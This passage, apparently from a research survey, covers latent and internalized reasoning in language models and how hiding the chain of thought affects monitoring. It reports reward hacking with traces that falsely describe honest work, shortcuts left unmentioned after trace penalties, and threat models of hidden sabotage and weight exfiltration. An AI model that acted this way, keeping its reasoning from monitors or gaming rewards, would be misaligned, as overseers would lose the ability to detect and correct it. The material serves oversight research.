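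Their full method learns what to compress. A small decoder drafts up to five upcoming tokens, and a gate estimates how reliable each one is. If the first few pass a threshold, the system replaces them with a single vector, and otherwise the model writes the next token as usual. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the whole system with the reward

r = correct · (α − β·T)

where "correct" is 1 or 0, T is the number of reasoning tokens the model writes, and α and β set the price of each token. Without the gate, accuracy on GSM8K-Hard fell from 29.7% to 1.7% before reinforcement learning. Raising the threshold keeps more text and makes the model more accurate, so a developer can choose the balance after training. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses a fixed proportion instead, keeping 20% of the tokens in each step as text.

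The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy in percent, and the average covers four sets of word problems. TokenSkip shortens the written reasoning by leaving out less informative tokens and doesn't use latent thoughts.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | Average | Written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT | 38.4 | 14.2 | 54.7 | 0 |
| Selective Latent Thinking | 75.3 | 35.1 | 72.7 | 33 |
| TokenSkip | 74.3 | 39.2 | 73.5 | 40 |
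| Explicit CoT | 82.2 | 50.2 | 79.2 | 70 |

Selective Latent Thinking recovered 0.74 of the average gap with less than half as much text. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, it shortened even solutions that were already written as equations, from 21 tokens to 11, and lost 2.6 points of accuracy, so the savings came from more than cutting filler words. But TokenSkip did about as well on Qwen3-4B with only seven more tokens per problem, and all the text it kept was readable.

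## Does the trained model still carry out the steps internally?

Training a model on written steps does not determine how it computes once the steps are removed. One model that learned multiplication by stepwise internalization gets every product right, but it groups the digits differently from the worked steps in its training examples. Researchers can often read the intermediate results of a word problem from the latent thoughts of small models that use them, but on some logic tasks the same models answer just as well without those thoughts. Researchers mainly disagree about what a readable result proves, because a model can hold a correct intermediate value that has no effect on its answer.

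### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A linear probe tests whether a hidden state contains a particular quantity, such as a running total. Researchers run the model on many problems, record the hidden state h at one layer and position, and fit a list of weights w so that w · h predicts the quantity. If the prediction works on new problems, the hidden state contains the quantity in a form that a weighted sum can recover. This doesn't show that the model uses the quantity, because the researchers trained the probe to extract it.

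The logit lens needs no training. It passes a hidden state through the model's own output stage, as if the model had to write a token at that point:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here, norm rescales the hidden state, W gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the most probable token for a latent thought is "30", and 30 is the result of the problem's first step, the thought seems to hold that result.

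Both methods only observe the model, so researchers have to change its hidden states to find out which ones affect the answer. In an ablation, they remove a state or replace it with something uninformative. In activation patching, they run the model on a problem and on a version with one number changed, then repeat the second run with a single hidden state copied in from the first. If the original answer comes back, that state carried the information that mattered. These interventions can mislead. Mixing two runs may produce a combination of states unlike any that occurred in training, and a network with two routes to an answer may perform just as well when researchers cut one of them.

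### How a two-layer model multiplies

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems. The model is small enough for researchers to examine its internal computations.

Number the digits of the two factors from the right, as a₀, a₁ and so on for one and b₀, b₁ and so on for the other. Each digit of the answer then depends on one total:

ĉ_k = (sum of a_i · b_j over all pairs with i + j = k) + r_{k−1}

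Here r_{k−1} is the carry from the previous place. The answer digit is the last digit of ĉ_k, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34, this gives:

| Place | Digit products | Total with carry | Answer digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the trained model, each attention head in the first layer attends to one pair of digits and stores a mixture of their two vectors at the current position. Different positions store different pairs. When the model writes an answer digit, the second layer attends to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. For the hundreds digit of a four-digit problem, for example, it reads the pair (a₂, b₀) from the position of b₀, and the pairs (a₁, b₁) and (a₀, b₂) from the position of b₂. It reads the pairs for the carry from other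 positions.

The written steps in training used partial products (48 and 360 for 12 × 34) and a running sum. The circuit that Bai and colleagues describe instead uses only digit pairs grouped by place, so neither 48 nor 360 appears in it.

Their evidence comes from three sources. They swapped single digits in the question and measured how each answer digit responded. They fitted probes for ĉ_k, which were far more accurate than probes fitted to a model trained without the steps. They also averaged the attention patterns over 1,000 problems. They did not patch the stored pairs, so the results show where the information is stored and which positions the second layer attends to, but not that changing a stored pair would change the answer accordingly.

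### Why ordinary training misses this method

When the same network trained on questions and answers alone, it got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. It quickly learned the first two digits from the right and the leftmost one, then the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in between. Once it had learned the others, only these four still produced a training signal, but the loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled on a solution that lacked the connections to distant digits, and that small adjustments could not improve it. A 12-layer network got stuck at the same point.

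To test this explanation, they added a second loss that trained two attention heads to predict the running total ĉ_k at each answer digit. The two-layer network then reached 99% without training on written steps. It looked up digit pairs in a similar way, but one of its heads also attended to all the digits it needed at once. So even a loss on the exact running total did not fully determine how the network computed it.

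Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that the distant connections come from writing the numbers in a line and giving them to a transformer, not from multiplication itself. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 weights that sees only neighboring cells. Trained on numbers of up to 6 bits, it made no errors in tests on 4,096-bit numbers. But the grid supplies the digit products at the start, and the training covers every intermediate state. The largest problems also took about 4,100 steps, so this network is closer to one that writes out its working than to one that has internalized it. The result is compatible with Bai and colleagues' account of where a transformer gets stuck.

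### When the internal steps match the written ones

Two proofs about parity reach opposite results because they assume different networks and schedules. In Huang and colleagues' level-by-level method, each layer of a network designed for the task ends up computing one level of the deleted steps.

Tsilivis and colleagues analyze a one-layer network that writes running results as its steps. For the bits 1, 1, 0, 1, it first learns to write 1, 0, 0, 1, where each digit records whether the number of ones so far is odd. Training then deletes these digits, starting from the left. The final network adds the relevant bits in a single sum, here 3, and a fixed function returns 1 because 3 is odd. It gives the same answer as before on every input, but it no longer computes the running results.

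The experiments also support this. Even a one-layer transformer sometimes internalized a counter, although with only one layer it cannot update the state layer by layer.

### What the latent thoughts contain

Latent thoughts occupy their own positions, which makes them easier to compare with written steps. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied two versions of each of Coconut and CODI, one built on GPT-2 Small and the other on Llama-3.2-1B. Each of the four models used six latent thoughts.

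The researchers first ended latent mode early. On the logic benchmarks ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent thoughts as with six. The researchers then trained models that could answer directly, in written steps or through latent thoughts, so that all three modes had the same training. On the logic benchmarks, Coconut was no more accurate with latent thoughts than when it answered directly, and CODI's accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points. Latent thoughts did matter on GSM8K, so the researchers looked for steps mainly in word problems.

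In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The logit lens shows 30, 40 and 70, in that order, among the most probable tokens for Coconut's thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated this check. Their program checked the ten most probable tokens for each thought and counted a solution as found if every result appeared after the numbers that went into it.

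| Problems on which the program found a correct solution | Coconut on GPT-2 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, using numbers from the thoughts only | 65% | 8–17% |
| Right answers, using numbers from the question as well | 93% | 65–71% |

The large difference between the other three models' rows means their thoughts usually hold results such as 30 and 40 but not the 10, 3, 5 and 8 that produced them. When the models answered wrongly, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time, if numbers from the question are counted. In those cases, the thoughts encoded a wrong solution more strongly. Solutions from unrelated problems turned up 2% to 8% of the time, even when the program could choose the best of five, so chance explains little of the program's success at finding correct solutions.

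In a second test, which did not need the reference solution, the researchers proposed a calculation for each thought, changed one number in the question, and checked whether the thought's most probable number changed to match. For instance, if they changed the number of crosswords Carmen solved to 6, the thought's 30 should become 60. They tried three changes per step on 460 problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, they verified a full solution for 93% of right answers when at least one of the three changes had to produce the expected number, and for 67% when all three did. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers.

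This is better evidence than decoding alone, because it shows that the thoughts follow the calculation. But the model can also read the changed number directly from the question when it answers, so the test doesn't show that the answer depends on the thought.

### The same patterns in models without feedback

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) looked for the best-known patterns in models that lack the mechanism thought to cause them. Their main control model went through the same training stages as Coconut, but used learned pause tokens where Coconut feeds hidden states back as input.

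In ProsQA, the probability that Coconut assigns to the correct branch rises from the first thought to the second, and the model becomes less uncertain. Hao and colleagues took this as a sign that the model searches over many paths. But the control, which has no feedback, showed the same pattern. The pattern reversed in a version of Coconut that kept the feedback but mixed examples from other stages into training. On GSM8K, the control's pause positions matched intermediate results from the written solution more often than CODI's thoughts did, although the control solved far fewer problems.

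The researchers then removed the thoughts, or the pause tokens, from the trained models. All four use GPT-2 Small, and the scores are in percent correct:

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause-token control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

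The control lost 5 points on GSM8K and CODI lost 16, so the number of readable steps is a poor indicator of how much a model relies on them. The version with mixed stages did better on GSM8K without its thoughts.

The control is limited as evidence because it also trained on written solutions, and its pause positions can compute intermediate results in parallel. Finding steps in the control shows that a model can produce them without feedback, but it doesn't show that the steps aren't real.

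Patching gave a similar division between tasks. Aswal and colleagues measured recovery as

recovery = 1 − D_patched / D_corrupted

where D is the distance between a run's predictions and those for the original question. Patching the thoughts recovered nothing on ProsQA. On GSM8K, a single thought recovered little, but all six together recovered more than any other set of positions in both versions of Coconut and in CODI.

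They argue that influence is a matter of degree. Even on ProsQA, they could change Coconut's answers by greatly amplifying the parts of a thought to which the loss is most sensitive, while random directions had less effect. This is only weak influence, because the largest amplification was a hundredfold and such thoughts would not arise in normal use.

In a related argument about a chess model trained like Coconut, Kshirsagar argues that the model's ability lies in its trained weights and not in a scratchpad of latent thoughts. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that CODI's thoughts move between two clusters and infers that the model works by classification. *Observable Patterns* also gives reason for caution about this inference, because the shape of a path through hidden states doesn't establish what the path does.

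### Can thoughts stand in for the text?

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, set a different test. If latent thoughts replace written reasoning, the model should make the same predictions after the thoughts as after the text. They measure this with

R = 1 − D(thoughts) / D(nothing)

where D is the distance from the predictions the model makes after reading the written reasoning. R is 1 if the thoughts do the job as well as the text and 0 if they are no better than leaving the reasoning out. As controls, the researchers used random vectors and thoughts from a different question.

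CODI and SIM-CoT recovered most of the text's effect on GSM8K and beat both controls. CoLaR failed this test, as did Soft Thinking and two other methods that involve no training. Models also answered more questions correctly where R was high. The paper's results are therefore more favourable to trained latent reasoning than its title suggests. However, it reports that every method did poorly on compression, because the model, when prompted, could recover little about the question or the answer from the thoughts.

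A high R still shows only that the thoughts affect the next words in a similar way to the written steps, not that they contain those steps. SIM-CoT trains each thought to match a particular step, yet its thoughts replaced the text less well than CODI's did.

### Steering a model through its thoughts

The most hopeful study is *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which covers Coconut and CODI models with up to 8 billion weights. A simple linear map brought the latent thoughts much closer to the hidden states of a model writing the corresponding steps. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, rose by 0.61. Chang and colleagues then changed the thoughts and counted how often the answer changed:

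| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought toward the answer state of a stored example | 21.5% |
| Move an early thought in the direction that favors the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Insert the thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

In the paper's experiments, an edit aimed at a particular answer changed about twice as many answers as removing every thought. Editing the thoughts is therefore a good way to influence the model, but the model mostly manages without them. Replacing the thoughts with those from another problem hardly ever changed the answer, while doing the same with written reasoning nearly always did. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's description of the early thoughts as causal hubs and the full sequence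 as a transferable plan. They also fit Hao and colleagues' finding that a Coconut model with 8 billion weights was barely more accurate than its no-CoT baseline.

Steering also improved accuracy on mathematics by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The largest gain was for Coconut on Qwen3-8B, which rose from 50.4% to 52.2% on GSM8K, but it came from the edit toward the correct answer, which can't count as better reasoning because it uses the answer. Moving thoughts along the linear map doesn't require the answer, and it added 0.7 to 1.5 points.

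These studies disagree more about how to interpret the measurements than about the measurements themselves. Dilgren and Wiegreffe agree with Aswal and colleagues that small models don't need latent thoughts on ProsQA but do use them in arithmetic. The disagreement is over what decodable steps show. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think the models probably solve word problems by the expected steps, and Chang and colleagues call the thoughts faithful encodings of reasoning. Aswal and colleagues reject any such conclusion without matched controls and interventions. The changed-question test is good evidence that the intermediate results are real, but the pause-token control shows that finding them doesn't establish how much the model relies on them.

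### A readable step that the answer does not use

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, made the distinction testable by training a three-layer CODI model on a task in which they knew every intermediate value. The rule is

s_1 = x_1, and s_t = s_{t−1} · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, s_2 is 55 mod 50, or 5, and the answer s_3 is 21.

The model formed all the intermediate values when a problem had two or three updates, but only the last one or two were readable when it had four to 31. The model can still reach the right answer because some steps discard information. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, leaves only five possible results, so early inputs often stop mattering. When Liang and Pan used the prime modulus 41, where no step loses information this way, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate value disappeared from the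 thoughts.

Training the model to write out its steps affected its internal computation but did not make it carry out the whole chain. The late values remained readable when the researchers stopped matching the hidden states of teacher and student, but not when they also stopped training the model to write out its steps.

In the shortest version of the task, a value could be read from a thought even where the model did not use it. The logit lens decoded s_2 from all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and probes gave it a probability close to 1. Liang and Pan then changed x_2 in the question and restored one original hidden state at a time. Restoring the state at the marker that opens latent mode recovered every correct answer. Restoring the first thought recovered about 80% and the second about 70%, but restoring any of the later ones recovered none.

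The researchers also blocked the answer position from reading the thoughts and their markers, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. Letting it read any one of the first four thoughts restored most of the accuracy. The third and fourth thoughts therefore hold copies that the model can use, although correcting one of them doesn't outweigh the wrong values elsewhere. s_2 was also readable in the fifth and sixth thoughts, but neither test showed that the answer depended on those copies.

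Liang and Pan also swapped in states from a problem with the same last input but a different s_2. The answer changed mainly when they swapped states at the opening marker or the first two thoughts. A swap like this is needed to show that an answer depends on a step, because it tests whether the new value carries through to the result. Decoding shows only that the value can be read from the states.

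## What do overseers lose when the trace disappears?

When a model stops writing out its reasoning, its overseers can no longer follow how it reached an answer or read what it plans to do next. They still see the answer and the model's actions, but in OpenAI's tests monitors usually learned much less from these than from the chain of thought. The loss may be smaller than those tests suggest, because traces sometimes leave out what drove the model's behavior. Traces are most dependable on tasks that the model can't do without writing out its steps.

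### What a written trace is good for

Suppose a model gives 388 as the answer to 12 × 34. If it writes "48 + 340 = 388", an overseer can see that it multiplied 12 by 30 wrongly and did the rest correctly. If it writes only "388", the overseer may know that the answer is wrong but not which step failed, or whether the same fault will affect other problems.

A trace helps in this way only if people can follow it and it doesn't skip too much. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call these properties legibility and coverage. A trace has full coverage if it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. In their study, a language model rated traces from several frontier models on difficult benchmarks, and the traces scored well on both properties.

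Written steps matter more when nobody can check the answer directly. Anyone can test a proposed factor of a large number by dividing, so the working hardly matters. No quick test exists for a claim that one transit design will cost less than another, but if the model gives separate estimates for construction, maintenance and disruption, an overseer can compare each with past projects. Without those estimates, the overseer has to trust the conclusion or redo the analysis.

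Developers can also reward the steps during training, which researchers call process supervision. A model that reaches 408 through two errors that cancel out then receives less reward than one that reasons correctly. With latent thoughts, developers would first have to work out what each vector represents.

For models that act as agents, the trace can also give a warning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning behind them. A bank transfer may look ordinary in a list of actions but suspicious if the model has just written that it is transferring the money because a website told it to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of reasoning that models have actually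 produced. Traces have also helped developers notice that a model knew it was in a safety test, which makes its good behavior there less informative.

### Why hard tasks force reasoning into text

Korbak and colleagues, a group of about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and government institutes, give two reasons why a model might reveal its reasoning. It may be unable to do the task without writing out its reasoning (necessity), or it may tend to write it out even when it doesn't need to (propensity). Propensity is useful but unreliable, since changes in training could remove it.

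The argument from necessity starts with the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers. These probably require planning, and planning requires working memory to hold one result while computing the next. An ordinary transformer can carry a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing a token, so any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through text. People can normally read that text because models learn to write from human language. The limited depth that makes hard problems difficult to internalize therefore also protects overseers.

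Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the main gaps in this argument. It shows that some of the reasoning has to appear in the trace, but not that the incriminating part does. A model might need to write thousands of words to plan a change to a large program, yet decide to sabotage it in a few steps that stay in the hidden states. Some harmful actions also need little reasoning. For example, an agent with access to a company's database could delete it with one command.

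They call monitorability fragile because developers could lose it without meaning to. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not specifically encourage readable traces, and in earlier experiments models trained this way drifted away from legible English. Rewarding a trace for looking good, or penalizing it for being long, could make the text a less accurate reflection of the computation behind the answer. Even training on final answers alone can affect the trace, because the same weights produce both.

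Their list of threats also includes latent architectures, such as Coconut and Geiping and colleagues' looped model, which might not need to put any of their reasoning into words. Coconut threatens the argument most directly because its latent thoughts carry results from the last layer back to the first without text. A looped model raises the limit on how many steps it can take between tokens but doesn't remove it. Stepwise internalization doesn't change that limit but trains the model to do more of its work within it.

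It is uncertain whether developers of frontier models will adopt latent reasoning. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities, who disagreed about whether latent reasoning would become dominant.

### How much does the trace tell a monitor?

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The monitors are themselves language models, and the evaluations are of three types:

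| Type | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something, such as adding a hint to the question | Whether the change influenced the model |
| Process | Choose a problem with few valid solutions and have experts list them | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Measure a property of the output, such as whether code exploits a flaw in its tests | Whether the output has that property |

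Intervention evaluations have a complication, because a model that receives a hint might have answered correctly without it. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, allow for this with the score

score = min(share of correct answers flagged / share caused by the hint, 1)

Suppose a model gets a question right on 40% of attempts without a hint and 80% with one. At least half of its correct answers with the hint are then due to the hint. If the monitor flags 30% of all correct answers given with the hint as relying on it, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

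Wang and colleagues used this score to compare looped models with ordinary models of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. Running Ouro for six or eight loops instead of its usual four lowered the score on some tasks, but these declines appeared when the researchers had told the model to conceal the hint. The results are only mildly reassuring about latent reasoning, because the models were small and all still wrote out their steps.

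OpenAI reports a different score, g-mean². As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it, this is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. Suppose a coding agent cheats in 50 of 200 runs. A monitor flags 40 of these 50 and correctly clears 135 of the 150 honest runs, so

g-mean² = (40 / 50) × (135 / 150) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

A monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on 150 of the 200 runs but would score 0. One that flagged everything would also score 0, and random flagging scores at most 0.25.

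The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so it suits comparisons better than predictions about real use. If only one run in 1,000 involved cheating, the same monitor would catch 8 of the 10 cases in 10,000 runs and raise 999 false alarms. Korbak and colleagues point out that a high rate of false alarms can be acceptable when having the model try again takes few resources.

In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Letting monitors reason for longer also helped more when they could read the trace. A monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the model it watches. Earlier in 2025, *CoT Monitoring* showed that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task) by reading the reasoning of the stronger o3-mini.

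Most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable in the OpenAI tests, but monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user. Over two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and otherwise changed little.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of about 100. When a large model reasoned briefly, a smaller one could usually reach similar capability by reasoning longer, while being easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model takes more computation and sometimes slightly reduces capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Internalizing the steps makes the opposite trade, saving computation but giving up the text.

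These results are closer to an estimate of what an overseer would lose if someone hid the trace than a direct measure of what happens when a model stops writing one. The monitors that saw only actions were tested on models that did write out their reasoning, and a model that had internalized that reasoning might act differently.

### When the trace leaves out the real reason

Overseers lose less when the trace disappears if traces often omit what drove the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raised the concern that traces from models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this, and later experiments have strengthened it.

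In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models with reinforcement learning on tasks where they could cheat. In runs that penalized a model for moving too far from its original behavior, the model learned to cheat while its chain of thought described an honest attempt at the problem. A monitor that trusted those traces could have done worse than one that looked only at the code.

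Google produced a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of shortcut-related terms fell by 61%, but features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

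Anyone tracking only the model's vocabulary would have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused their decline in the original run. Google cites the accident to illustrate why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

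A misleading trace could be worse than none, because overseers who trust it might relax other checks. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that an innocent-looking chain of thought can create a false sense of safety.

Traces may be losing value anyway. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale, and has already reported a substantial decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. If this continues, a developer who gives up the trace for speed will lose less than the 2025 results imply.

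### Why an incomplete trace still helps

Korbak and colleagues reply that a trace doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Many tests of omission involve something the model can do without writing, such as adopting an answer the user suggested. If the model doesn't mention the suggestion, this shows that it doesn't always think aloud when it doesn't need to. When a task does require writing, the model can't leave out the whole chain and still succeed.

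Chang and colleagues found direct evidence that written reasoning can determine the answer. When they swapped in the written reasoning from another problem, the answer nearly always changed, whereas swapping latent thoughts hardly ever changed it. The text was clearly part of the computation, though it may not have included every influence on the answer.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a way to measure partial information. It bases its conditions for successful monitoring on the quantity

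I(Z; O | X)

where X is the prompt, Z is the trace and O is the output. This is the amount that someone who knows the prompt can learn about the output from the trace.

A simplified example using the Google figures illustrates this. Suppose a coding agent cheats in half of its runs and never mentions cheating in the honest ones. Determining whether a given run involved cheating takes one bit of information. On average, the trace provides 0.74 bits if 11.2% of the cheating goes unmentioned and 0.43 bits if 36.4% does, compared with zero if the model writes no reasoning.

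The objection is still a good reason not to treat a clean trace as proof of good behavior. In the same example, a run with no mention of cheating has a 10% chance of being dishonest at the lower rate of omission and a 27% chance at the higher one. But mentions of cheating remain strong evidence of it at both rates, so the objection is a poor reason to stop reading traces for signs of bad behavior. In May 2026, speaking personally rather than for the institute or the experts it interviewed, Jordan Taylor said that AI systems that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught, for instance through their chains of thought, but expected this to get harder.

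The information-theory paper also helps explain why the trace is most useful when the output is complex. It assumes that the property the monitor is looking for depends only on the prompt and the output, so a monitor with unlimited ability could ignore the trace. Real monitors can't fully analyze a large program or a plan for a city, so a description of how the model produced it can keep them from missing something important.

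Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the trace may not contain the particular fact an overseer needs. Fewer tasks also require written reasoning as models learn to do more without it, whether or not their developers trained them to. A model that has internalized all its steps doesn't need to write them out even for a difficult task.

### Overseen in training, hidden in use

This loss is especially clear in iterated amplification, which depends on human oversight. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, a human expert works with copies of the model to produce training data, and an overseer can examine how they split up each question. The trained model gives only the final answer. For the permutation question, it gives the item's position after 40 applications of the rule, but not its position halfway through.

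Overseers of such a model know how the team produced its training answers, but not whether the model follows the same procedure. The designers expected that it generally would not. Stepwise internalization leaves overseers in a similar position. Even if every worked solution in the training data is correct, the model may learn a different method. Bai and colleagues' multiplication model, for example, learned to group the digits differently from the solutions it was trained on.

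Some assurance remains, because the team can still break down a sample of questions and compare the results with the model's direct answers. The subquestions have to be broken down too, since copies of the same model answer them and may share its errors. The permutation question can be fully expanded into 40 single lookups that anyone can verify. The last level of the transit question still contains estimates and judgments, so even the full tree doesn't give a certain answer.

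If 300 randomly chosen answers all match reliable results, an overseer can be about 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would pass that test only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This test would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 questions. The estimate also applies only to questions like those in the sample. For example, some of Tsilivis and colleagues' internalized counters did much worse on sequences with unusual totals.

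When a model's answer fails a check, the overseer learns that the model was wrong but not which part of its internal computation failed, unless interpretability tools can recover it. If the model is acting as an agent, checking afterwards is too late to stop a harmful action that a monitor might have blocked by reading a written plan.

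## How much can frontier models do without written reasoning?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can solve some math problems without writing any reasoning first. According to the UK AISI, it can solve about half of those that would take a person 30 minutes. The true figure may be lower, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, but a separate estimate on a wider set of tasks is similar. OpenAI says it did not train Astra to shorten or hide its reasoning. Much of the ability probably comes from getting better at predicting ordinary text, and architectural changes can add to it.

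### Why models come to need fewer steps

Deng and colleagues taught GPT-2 Small to multiply without writing out steps by deliberately deleting the steps. Larger models learn to do some of the same work during pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose a web page includes the sentence "The club bought 34 tickets at $12 each and paid $408." The page doesn't show the working, so the model has to predict "408" from the earlier text alone. A model that can compute 12 × 34 internally will predict the number better than one that can't, so training rewards the calculation even though nobody set out to teach it.

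As models improve, they can directly answer more of the problems that once required a chain of thought. Researchers track this change using the no-CoT time horizon, which measures what a model achieves without written reasoning, and opaque serial depth, which measures how much sequential computation its design allows.

### The no-CoT time horizon

A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time without written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt published no-CoT time horizons for mathematics in December 2025, and a 2026 paper known as *Think Fast* estimated them on a wider range of tasks. To estimate a horizon, researchers give a model many tasks, note how long each would take a person, and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. Such a curve usually has the form

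P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability is one half. With H = 30 minutes and β = 1, for example, a model would complete 75% of ten-minute tasks and 33% of one-hour tasks.

Across 35 open-weight models, the paper found that it took about 4.2 times as many weights to double the horizon. Since log 2 / log 4.2 is about 0.48, the horizon H grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights N:

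H ∝ N^0.48

Across existing models, having 100 times as many weights goes with a horizon about nine times as long. Larger models usually train on more text as well, so this trend does not isolate the effect of size.

A horizon of 30 minutes doesn't mean that a model does half an hour of human thinking in one forward pass. A person spends much of that time recalling facts, writing things down and trying approaches that fail. The model may recognize the right approach immediately. It may also have seen the problem before, in which case it needs very little computation, but the problem still counts as a 30-minute task.

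### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), all at Google DeepMind, define a limit on hidden reasoning based on a network's design rather than its test scores in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. This limit, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token. They calculated upper bounds for the open-weight Gemma 3 models and released a program that does the same for other networks. Using this program, they found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, probably have lower depth than models that use all of them.

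The definition doesn't specify what counts as interpretable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard and calls the resulting measure NLS depth (for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth). An output counts as interpretable if the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. The model may output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, and its developers must not have repurposed those tokens to encode some other kind of data. Coconut's latent thoughts and weighted mixtures of several tokens both fail this test.

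The researchers, who work at Redwood Research, treat the computation as a circuit in which each gate combines two 32-bit numbers into one. The depth is the longest path through the circuit that doesn't cross a readable output. The circuit may have at most 10^26 gates, which excludes shallow circuits that are impossibly large. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

D = L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

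where L is the number of layers, d is the length of a hidden state, n is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms appear because gates can add numbers in pairs. Adding 8,192 numbers takes 13 rounds, since 2^13 = 8,192.

Consider a 120-layer model with hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a text of 262,144 tokens, which is 2^18. Each layer contributes

4 × 13 + 18 + 17 = 87

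so the whole model has a depth of 120 × 87 = 10,440. For a looped model, the depth of one loop is multiplied by the number of loops. For a model with latent thoughts, the depth of a forward pass is multiplied by the number of thoughts. The table applies these rules to two versions of GPT-2 Small, which has hidden states of 768 numbers and reads up to 1,024 tokens, and to several hypothetical models:

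| Model | Layers in sequence | Approximate NLS depth |
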